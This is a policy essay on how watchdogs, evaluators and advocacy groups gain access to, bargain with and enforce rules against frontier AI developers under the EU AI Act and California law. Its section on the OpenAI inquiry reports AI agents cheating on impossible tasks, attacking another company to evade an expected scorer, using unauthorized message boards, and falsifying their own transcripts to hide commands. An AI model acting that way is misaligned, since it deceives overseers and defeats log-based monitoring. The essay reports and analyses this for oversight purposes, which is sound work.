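A few groups get extra access through the AI Act's Advisory Forum, whose members come from companies and civil society. On 16 November, the AI Office briefed the forum on enforcement and on technological developments, including incidents. One of the forum's two new co-chairs, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group. Members may be able to ask follow-up questions at a briefing, which makes it more useful than a press release. But Article 78 still stops officials from sharing the confidential parts of what OpenAI and Anthropic told them.

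### The inquiry at OpenAI

METR and Redwood got much closer to the evidence on the Hugging Face attack. Their three investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), describe the terms of the investigation in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreement excluded:

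- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- how extensive the security breach was;
- whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, and how training had produced the behavior;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were any good.

An authority deciding whether to punish OpenAI would need answers to most of these questions. The investigation also covered only an agreed period, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from the last week of it. The investigators couldn't check OpenAI's statements that agents were using unauthorized message boards in training from May and that they went on compromising the company's own systems after 13 July.

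The investigators' access improved over the course of their visits. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice, for six days in all. By the last visit, they also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. A simple search for agents that had used the board provided another set of 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the first.

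To find out what was still missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded from this that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Nobody could run this check from a published report alone. The original two-day visit would have left the investigators relying on OpenAI's selection.

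The outside reviewers couldn't question the main model, an internal prototype that OpenAI had locked away after the incident, or search the company's systems themselves. They did interview nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the prototype was trained and used. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. This is useful to outside groups because someone who isn't an OpenAI employee has seen what is missing.

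The investigators also found that many tasks in the test were impossible (30% to 40%, by its designers' estimate), which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The agents believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and catch them, and they attacked another company partly to get around that check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check.

Some agents also learned to falsify their own records, so that a transcript showed one command while a different one ran. About 7% of the transcripts contained these fakes. The investigators found only small tests, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden fakes. This matters to anyone who plans to oversee AI by reading its logs, including the AI Office.

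Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a tough report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They say this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A group with a legal right to the files wouldn't depend on companies to invite it back.

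Readers must mostly rely on OpenAI for answers to the excluded questions. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it brought in other advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The METR and Redwood team didn't see that report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's documents several times, and it can publish an unfavorable verdict and still be invited back. When METR (2025) examined an early report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage work, it obtained further evidence that wasn't public and judged the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) later read the unredacted version of a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately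 support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was weak evidence.

METR's review of Anthropic's next risk report, from August, focused on a difference between the public and private versions that ordinary readers could not have found. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was arguably accurate, but it was more reassuring than the evidence behind it.

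For a fuller assessment, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. According to METR's summary, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, their access included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, internal documents on research done by AI, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

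METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed most of the speedup to Anthropic's use of AI in research, and found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months.

The public can check only part of this. METR could publish that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores has been about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, from METR's full report of about 100 pages.

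METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, includes METR's assessment that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, that its researchers disagreed among themselves, and that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

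Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because if METR is right about the speedup, publishing its causes could make the danger worse. But it doesn't explain why officials, or a few vetted people from a watchdog, shouldn't read the full report in confidence. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

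METR gets much more access than other evaluators. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let it study their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. By contrast, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to a five-day evaluation of OpenAI's Astra model and then got four business days, NPR reports. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

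OpenAI's newer agreements define publication rights more clearly. In November it signed up four evaluators, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined.

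### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them which records exist and what the numbers mean. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information." CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

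OpenAI disputed this and pointed to its continuing work with independent safety organizations. Both accounts could be partly true, since a message to an evaluator may contain information that company policy forbids an employee to share. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished a real leak or a useful conversation without seeing the messages and the policy. Either way, other employees may say less if they aren't sure what the policy allows.

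California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the Attorney General, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. It doesn't protect them for talking to an evaluator or a public-interest group. An engineer who told METR that OpenAI had left out an important set of transcripts would have to rely on the contract between the two organizations, or on other laws, for protection.

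### Could groups cope with more information?

A small group could have the right to see everything and still learn little. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how too much information can shut people out of American rulemaking. Agencies must consider whatever interested parties send them, and the law does almost nothing to make those parties keep it short or useful. Wagner, a law professor, calls this lack of limits filter failure. Companies with plenty of lawyers and engineers can send letters, memos, technical comments and petitions at every stage. Groups with less money can't keep up with the reading, so they drop out, and officials hear mainly from the companies.

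The result is information capture, in which a party gains control of a decision because its information takes so much work to deal with. Unlike the capture that Ayres and Braithwaite modeled, it doesn't require officials to sympathize with the company. The company doesn't have to intend it, either. In Wagner's account, a participant can win just by wearing its opponents down.

Wagner's main examples are pollution rules, and the idea does not fit well with what AI developers publish. Watchdogs complain more about missing information than about too much of it. NPR notes that the reports accompanying new models often give few details of how the developer reached its results, and the main problem with METR's report on Anthropic was that little of the evidence survived. There is also no sign that OpenAI tried to overwhelm its investigators with data, since they had asked for more.

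The idea fits the raw evidence much better. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to several million tokens, the units of text that models process, each about three-quarters of a word. Even if the average were only one million, one person reading full time at 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years to finish them.

METR and Redwood had six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents. OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 worth of free computing for this and raised its usage limits tenfold so that they could finish. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, and made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart. An investigator half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

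The agents that did the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and that it once failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. They found no specific case of it lying to them but weren't confident they would have caught one. Greenblatt expects the problem to get worse with future models.

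A union that won the right to read OpenAI's files would need a large computing budget to have AI read them, and staff who could tell when the AI made mistakes. AI has made reading much cheaper than it was when Wagner wrote, but findings that nobody can check are a poor basis for accusing a company of breaking the law. The AI Office could have the same problem if it used its powers to demand raw logs, because it has only a few dozen safety staff to go through them.

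Wagner proposes making participants filter what they submit. For AI, a law could require developers to hand over raw records with an honest guide to the most important ones, and penalize them for leaving something out. METR's report on Anthropic includes a rough version of such a guide, a table of the important evidence that shows what METR could and couldn't discuss. Wagner would also have courts defer less to an agency when only one side could take part, which would give officials a reason to help weaker groups keep up.

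### Who sees what

Apart from the occasional briefing, advocacy groups currently have only public information, though they may be much better than most people at interpreting it. Evaluators can see more than some authorities can, but only while the developer allows it.

| Information | Authority | Evaluator | Advocacy group | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and model reports | AI Office gets generally unredacted versions under the code; California relies on published ones | Full version if the developer shares it | Published version | Published version |
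| Incident reports | Yes | If the developer shares them | No | Anonymized annual summary in California from 2027 |
| Answers to the Commission's questions | Commission | No right to them | No, though Advisory Forum members get general briefings | Press reports |
| Agent transcripts and internal research data | Commission can demand them | By agreement, often for set questions and dates | Published excerpts | Published excerpts |

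## Where outside groups can negotiate

The second right in tripartism is to take part when a regulator and a firm negotiate a deal. Consultation and advice are weaker forms of involvement, because officials still decide alone after asking for views or, in the case of advice, after a body with a legal role gives its opinion. A group bargains only when the other parties need its agreement or would lose something without it. Groups concerned with frontier AI are often consulted and sometimes advise, but examples of bargaining are rare, and no regulator took part in the clearest one.

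### How the EU drafted its Code of Practice

The AI Act describes the duties of developers of general-purpose AI only in broad terms. The Code of Practice spells out what a company can do to meet them. A company that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

Drafting of the Code began on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 people, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Thirteen independent experts led four working groups and wrote the text. They received 354 written submissions on the first draft alone. Hundreds of groups took part, so the process met Ayres and Braithwaite's call for more than one group in any rulemaking.

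The European Commission also announced that developers, as the Code's "main addressees", would have their own workshops with the experts in each round of drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, counted 15 American companies in its investigation *Coded for Privileged Access*, nearly half of those invited. They included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

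The other 350 or so organizations could attend only the general meetings. They typed questions into an online tool and voted on each other's, and the AI Office normally took the top ten at each meeting. Participants couldn't unmute themselves, so anyone without a speaking slot could respond to a speaker only with emojis. Many groups had only one or two people to follow the whole process. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and never got one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterward to find allies. The Commission had promised everyone minutes of the developers' workshops, but insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants didn't receive them.

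There is a reasonable case for separate meetings. The companies that must carry out a rule often know best whether it can work, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act gives developers the leading role in drafting the Code and everyone else a supporting one. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain called the arrangement a compromise, since the law didn't oblige the AI Office to include civil society. Google complained that other participants heavily outweighed the developers. The other participants did outnumber the developers, but this gave them little influence because the experts wrote the text and nobody voted on it.

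### What changed between the drafts

The main dispute was over which risks developers would have to assess. The second draft separated "systemic risks", which were compulsory, from "additional risks for consideration". Google and Microsoft used identical wording in lobbying papers to national governments to ask that large-scale illegal discrimination move to the second category. The third draft, published in March 2025, made that change, and Tech Policy Press noted that the category had also gone from "additional" to "optional". Developers would have to assess a risk in that category only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

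The copyright rules became weaker too. The second draft required developers to carry out due diligence on datasets they got from others, but the third required only reasonable efforts to obtain information about those datasets. A nonprofit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted the rules on outside evaluation much less strongly than those on copyright. The evaluation rules were still weakened, and WITNESS, a human rights group that took part, objected that the third draft retreated from making outside evaluation the default.

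CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter from civil society groups to Henna Virkkunen, objected that measures against violations of fundamental rights and against child sexual abuse material had become voluntary. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), European lawmakers called it undemocratic to use a code of practice to narrow a law that Parliament and the member states had already agreed. This complaint is more fundamental than those about meetings because, in terms of Ayres and Braithwaite's bargaining example, the lawmakers believed that the drafting had moved the legal standard of 100 itself.

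Google and Microsoft asked for a change and then got it, so their request may have had an effect, but the experts might have made the change anyway. The Commission had made competitiveness a priority, and in February Vice President JD Vance had attacked European AI regulation at the Paris summit.

Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft of the Code. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organization, says the organizers told the groups that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process. Another participant worried that staying would let officials "rubber stamp" the result, but that leaving might weaken the Code further.

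Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl also planned to complain to the European Ombudsman about the consultants who supported the drafting. The lead firm, Wavestone, had helped Microsoft sell its Copilot assistant in France and won a Microsoft partner award. Insiders said the consultants organized meetings and summarized participants' written comments, which gave them some influence over what the experts noticed. A professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted cautioned that ties like Wavestone's to Microsoft don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

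Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the charge of favoritism, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had used the same channels (Kroet 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement, which offered the workshops only to developers. The Commission could have defended the workshops as necessary, but it denied that they made any difference.

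### What each side could withhold

Developers' ability to refuse to sign probably mattered more than the workshops. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that officials didn't want to give the companies everything, but had to give them enough to get their signatures. Meta announced in February 2025, five months before the final text, that it wouldn't sign.

In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argue that officials created this problem by treating signatures as the measure of success. Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Oueslati works at The Future Society, one of the nonprofits that later called for full enforcement. They write that, near the end of drafting, a few leading American companies met bilaterally with the Commission and were the only ones to see the latest text. Other participants had sent their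 last comments in March.

They also argue that the companies' threat was weaker than it looked. The Commission could have adopted the Code without any signatures, which would have made it the official way to judge compliance. A company that refused to follow it would have had to prove that its own methods worked equally well. That is legally correct, but a code that every major developer rejected would have been embarrassing, and the AI Office's small staff would have had to check each company's alternative separately. Public-interest groups had no comparable threat. If they refused to attend, as Reporters Without Borders did, the drafting would go on without them.

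The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. By March 2026, 24 developers had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta still refused. WITNESS saw some progress in the final text but thought it put private interests before civil society's requests on fundamental rights. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) is more favorable, describing the process as transparent and inclusive. It suggests that the AI Office publish an account of what it learned, including which meetings should be open and which closed. An easy improvement would be to let one or two civil society observers sit in on the developers' workshops, under the same confidentiality rules. They would have no veto, but they could tell whether a company's requests would make a rule more workable or only weaken it.

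The companies that signed now meet regularly in the Signatory Taskforce, whose fourth meeting covered the chapters on safety and copyright. The main standing body for civil society deals with the whole Act and has many more members.

### The Advisory Forum

The law establishes this body, the Advisory Forum, to advise the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The European Commission's *Article 67* reproduces the rules. The Commission appoints the forum's members for two years, and the membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The forum elects two co-chairs, meets at least twice a year and publishes an annual report. It may prepare opinions and recommendations "at the request of the Board or the Commission". The article does not give it the right to see a developer's files, join a meeting between officials and a company, or vote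 on a fine.

Even this forum took a long time to set up. Applications closed in September 2025, and the Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026. In April, 30 organizations, including the European consumer association BEUC and a public service union federation, had complained about the wait in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. They wrote that officials were meanwhile holding most of their discussions on how to apply the law with the AI Board, and that a group needed contacts in Brussels to have any say. By the time the forum first met on 19 June, it had missed the debates on guidelines for high-risk systems and on the AI Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act.

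The Commission chose 174 members for the EU AI Act Advisory Forum from more than 700 applicants. ECNL, a nonprofit law center with a seat on the forum, counts 36 members that represent registered nonprofits, about a fifth, and concludes that the balance is wrong (*Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, 2026). The figure doesn't quite prove this, because academics also count as non-commercial. But a trade association can be a registered nonprofit, so the number of groups that might oppose the industry could be below 36. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral all have seats, according to Brejlová's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu*.

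On 16 November the members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as co-chair for the non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, as co-chair for the commercial ones. The two sides are therefore equally represented among the co-chairs, though not among the members. The forum also adopted its rules of procedure, which ECNL had said would strongly affect whether it became a real check or another place for companies to lobby.

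At the same meeting, the AI Office presented the topics it wanted advice on, and members split into groups to discuss AI companions or AI agents (European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*). Agents are a sensible choice after the Hugging Face attack. But when a forum gives opinions on request, officials can keep it busy with useful general questions while they settle the difficult cases elsewhere. That same month, the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, and forum members took no part.

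### The Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel has 60 members, mostly academics. The Commission appoints them in a personal capacity, and they sign declarations of confidentiality. Some come from the main evaluators, including Hjalmar Wijk of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research.

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can decide by itself to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the legal conditions for having systemic risk. The panel may gather information on its own initiative, and the alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the members, so at least 31, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The Commission can then decide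 whether to use its powers to investigate.

After a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control, the AI Act's scientific panel also contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

| | Advisory Forum | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 174, from companies, civil society and academia | 60 independent experts |
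| Subject | The whole AI Act | Mainly general-purpose models |
| What it can do | Give opinions when the Commission or AI Board asks | Advise, and send alerts about particular models |
| Role in the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | General briefing on enforcement and incidents | Contributed questions |
| Must the Commission act on its view? | No | No |

The difference follows from the argument for technical experts. If the task is to notice that a model is dangerous, Wijk is a better choice than a consumer association. But members of the panel speak only for themselves, and several work for organizations that depend on developers for access. Apollo, for example, has an agreement with OpenAI to evaluate the company's models. The Commission publishes the members' declarations of interest, which helps. Giving the forum a similar right to raise an alarm, perhaps by majority vote of its non-commercial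 members, would have little downside, and the Commission would still be free to ignore the alarm.

### The petition over OpenAI's restructuring

In the United States, charity law gave outside groups their best opportunity to negotiate with a frontier developer. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it said it would explore turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would partly own but no longer control. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is responsible for ensuring that charitable assets serve their purpose, so OpenAI needed him at least not to oppose the change.

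More than 50 nonprofits, foundations and labor groups petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta in April 2025 to investigate and halt OpenAI's plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition*. LatinoProsperity, which works to build wealth in the Latino community, and the San Francisco Foundation led the coalition. The groups weren't AI specialists, but they didn't need that expertise because the dispute was about who would control a charity's property. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening the nonprofit and pointed to a new advisory commission that would hear from community leaders.

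Bonta had a strong position because SoftBank, which was leading a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, could invest less if the company didn't change its structure by the end of the year. Each month he spent asking questions left OpenAI less time to make the change.

In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, and said it had listened to civic leaders and to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October Bonta, the California attorney general, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company and let the restructuring go ahead. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the new corporation's directors. The nonprofit's safety committee could still stop the release of a model, and the directors had to put the mission ahead of shareholders' profits on questions of safety. OpenAI also promised to stay in California.

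These are significant terms, and the coalition may have helped to win them. It is impossible to say how much, because Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over the same plan, Meta had written to Bonta against it, and Bonta's office was already investigating. The coalition didn't negotiate or sign the memorandum, and could only make its case and wait. A group with a tripartite seat would have seen OpenAI's offers while they could still change, and could have asked, for instance, for an independent member on the safety committee.

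### A bargain without a regulator

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families and campaigns for children's online safety, was able to negotiate with OpenAI through California's ballot initiative process, which lets voters decide on a proposed law if its backers collect enough signatures. In late 2025 the group filed a measure on children and AI chatbots, and OpenAI filed a rival one. In January 2026 the two agreed to support a single measure that would require companies to estimate users' ages, give parents more control, stop targeting advertising at children and submit to independent safety audits.

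The group could bargain because it could put its own measure to the voters without OpenAI's consent. Suppose a strict measure would cost a company $200 million, and a campaign against it would cost $50 million and have a 50% chance of failing. Fighting the measure would then have an expected cost of $150 million, so the company would do better to accept any compromise that costs less.

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted a third party to watch the regulator and the firm. Here the firm and the group settled terms between themselves, with no official present to defend a standard that a legislature had set. Parents who wanted stricter rules and other children's groups were not part of the talks. The agreement settled only what the two would jointly propose, so it did not bind anyone else. Contestability therefore matters a great deal. If Common Sense Media had conceded too much, the remedy would be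 for another group to file a stricter measure, and collecting the more than half a million signatures needed is expensive.

Most groups don't have even this. The only signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 were President Trump and executives of six technology companies, with no union, consumer association or watchdog among them.

### Measuring influence

Access is easier to document than influence. Researchers have tried interviews, news reports and public comments, and each method misses something.

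In the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, agenda-setting came up most often, well ahead of companies' prestige and their influence on the media, which came up seven times each. These counts measure how often people who follow American policy closely thought of a channel of influence, not how well it works. Agenda-setting's lead is still striking, because the Advisory Forum lacks that power when the AI Office picks the Forum's topics. The researchers recommend independent funding for civil society and better access to policymaking.

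Birhane and colleagues studied 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection that experts had compiled because the articles dealt with capture. For the other 75, they narrowed more than 24,000 Google News results to 181 relevant Reuters articles and sampled from those. Two researchers read each article and marked the mechanisms of capture it reported.

At first the two readers agreed exactly on only 21 articles. They had at least one mechanism in common on 44 and none on 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped the cases they couldn't resolve. This is a legitimate way to build a careful description, but the low initial agreement shows that a different pair of readers might have counted a very different number of instances.

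Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles and 3% of the Reuters stories, while officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Some of the gap comes from how the experts chose their articles, but Reuters also can't report private meetings it doesn't know about. The rules of the developers' workshops on the Code forbade attributing remarks to anyone, so a count based on news stories would probably miss much of what happened there.

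*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines written public comments to American federal agencies, which usually have to invite them before issuing a rule. The researchers gathered 40 dockets (files on a proposed rule or a request for information) from 10 agencies, all strongly related to AI. They kept 2,664 of the 13,698 comments after removing short ones, duplicates from mass campaigns and files they couldn't read. A language model extracted the sources that each comment cited, and the researchers checked its output against a sample they had marked by hand.

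Comments from civil society groups cited about 2.3 times as many sources as comments of the same length from businesses (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.0), or around nine sources instead of four in a comment of typical length. Universities cited about as many sources as civil society groups, and far more research. Businesses were the largest group of commenters but offered less evidence than most of the others, which counts against the simplest version of Wagner's information capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material.

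A division of labor may be part of the explanation. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so a company can write a short letter and leave the documentation to its association. A company that can get a meeting also has less need to prove its case on the public record. The number of citations is also a poor measure of their quality. Thirty-eight organizations accounted for more than half of citations to a commenter's own work, and 13 of them were civil society groups.

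The study measures what commenters supplied, not what agencies did with it. Several earlier studies that Tran and colleagues review found that well-funded commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. In an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies have good reason to mention comments they reject, because doing so helps them defend the rule in court. An agency may therefore cite a watchdog's evidence in the official record and still decide against the watchdog.

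## Who can enforce the rules

A public-interest group that can't persuade officials to act could still protect the public if it had the right to sue the developer. This is the third right of tripartism, and no such group has it in full under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the EU's AI Act. In practice, groups accuse a developer in public and hope that an official takes up the case.

### Suing, complaining and sending tips

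A group with a right to sue can take its case to a judge, whatever officials think of the case. If the group instead has a right to a decision on its complaint, officials control the case but must reach a conclusion, which the group can usually challenge. If it can only submit tips, no one has to respond.

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people who complain to a data protection authority can take it to court if it ignores their complaint or doesn't update them within three months. A nonprofit can do this on their behalf.

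Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under California's SB 53. Safety employees can sue a developer that punishes them for reporting a danger, and if they win, the court can make the developer pay their legal fees. Anyone else, such as a union, can report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the law doesn't require the office to answer.

California's legislature made a different choice that year for companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners. Under SB 243, anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees.

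From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act imposes duties similar to SB 53's. The state's attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private parties cannot sue under it.

### Complaints under the AI Act

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organization complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account. It doesn't guarantee a decision or set a deadline. It is also poorly suited to complaints about frontier models, because these authorities mostly oversee finished AI systems, such as hiring tools, while the Commission supervises the general-purpose models those systems are built on.

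Article 89 does cover those models, but it lets only "downstream providers" complain, meaning companies that build AI systems on a model. The complaint must set out the facts, the provisions at issue and the reasons for suspecting a breach. Here too, the Act doesn't guarantee that the AI Office will answer or act. Like the car rental firms that Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind, downstream companies know the product and have a commercial reason to care about its faults. But a startup that depends on OpenAI's model may hesitate to report OpenAI. As a workaround, a watchdog might qualify by releasing a simple app built on the model, because the Act's definition of a provider includes those who offer a system for free.

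The Commission announced a complaints tool for alleged infringements, a whistleblower tool and a separate channel for downstream providers when its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, The Brussels Times reports. A consumer group can now write to the AI Office about OpenAI without first working out which article applies. Such complaints should help the Office, which has learned of some incidents from the press, but they don't entitle the group to a decision. A group that gets no reply can complain to the European Ombudsman, who can criticize the Commission but can't overrule it.

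Article 110 offers a less obvious route that comes closer to tripartism. It adds the AI Act to the list of laws that consumer organizations can enforce through collective lawsuits. An organization approved by a member state can ask a national court to stop an infringement that harms, or may harm, consumers' collective interests. To use this against a frontier developer, the organization would have to convince the court, without the AI Office's files, that a failure such as an inadequate risk assessment may harm consumers as a group. Most AI watchdogs aren't consumer organizations, so they would need to partner with one.

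| Law | Who can bring a case against a developer | What other outside groups can do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Attorney General; safety employees, over retaliation | Report an incident; write to the Attorney General |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | New York's attorney general | Write to the attorney general |
| AI Act, for general-purpose models | Commission; approved consumer organizations, if consumers' collective interests are at stake | Use the complaints tool, with no right to a decision |

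### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In California, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog founded by Tyler Johnston, has done the most to test SB 53 from outside. It made its first accusation within six weeks of the law taking effect.

OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal system for classifying dangerous capabilities. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, and that this failure to follow its own framework broke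 California's AI safety law.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company accepted that the wording was "ambiguous", but said the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, but that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute measures.

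The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI and the Midas Project agreed on most of the facts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that the company lacked definitive evidence that the model reached the high threshold, but treated it as high anyway and activated "the associated safeguards". The two sides disagreed about which safeguards those were. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. OpenAI called its statement a clarification, but if the Midas Project read the framework's original wording correctly, the statement was closer to an amendment. A court would then have to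 decide whether a company can properly amend its framework through a passage in a model's safety report.

No court had the chance to rule on the question. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Prosecutors normally respond this way, but the Midas Project was left unable to tell whether anyone in the office agreed with the group, and other developers were left unsure how strictly they had to read their own frameworks.

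### The missing risk tiers

The group's second set of allegations is simpler. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI committed to giving each new model a tier from one to three in every category, and each tier requires particular precautions.

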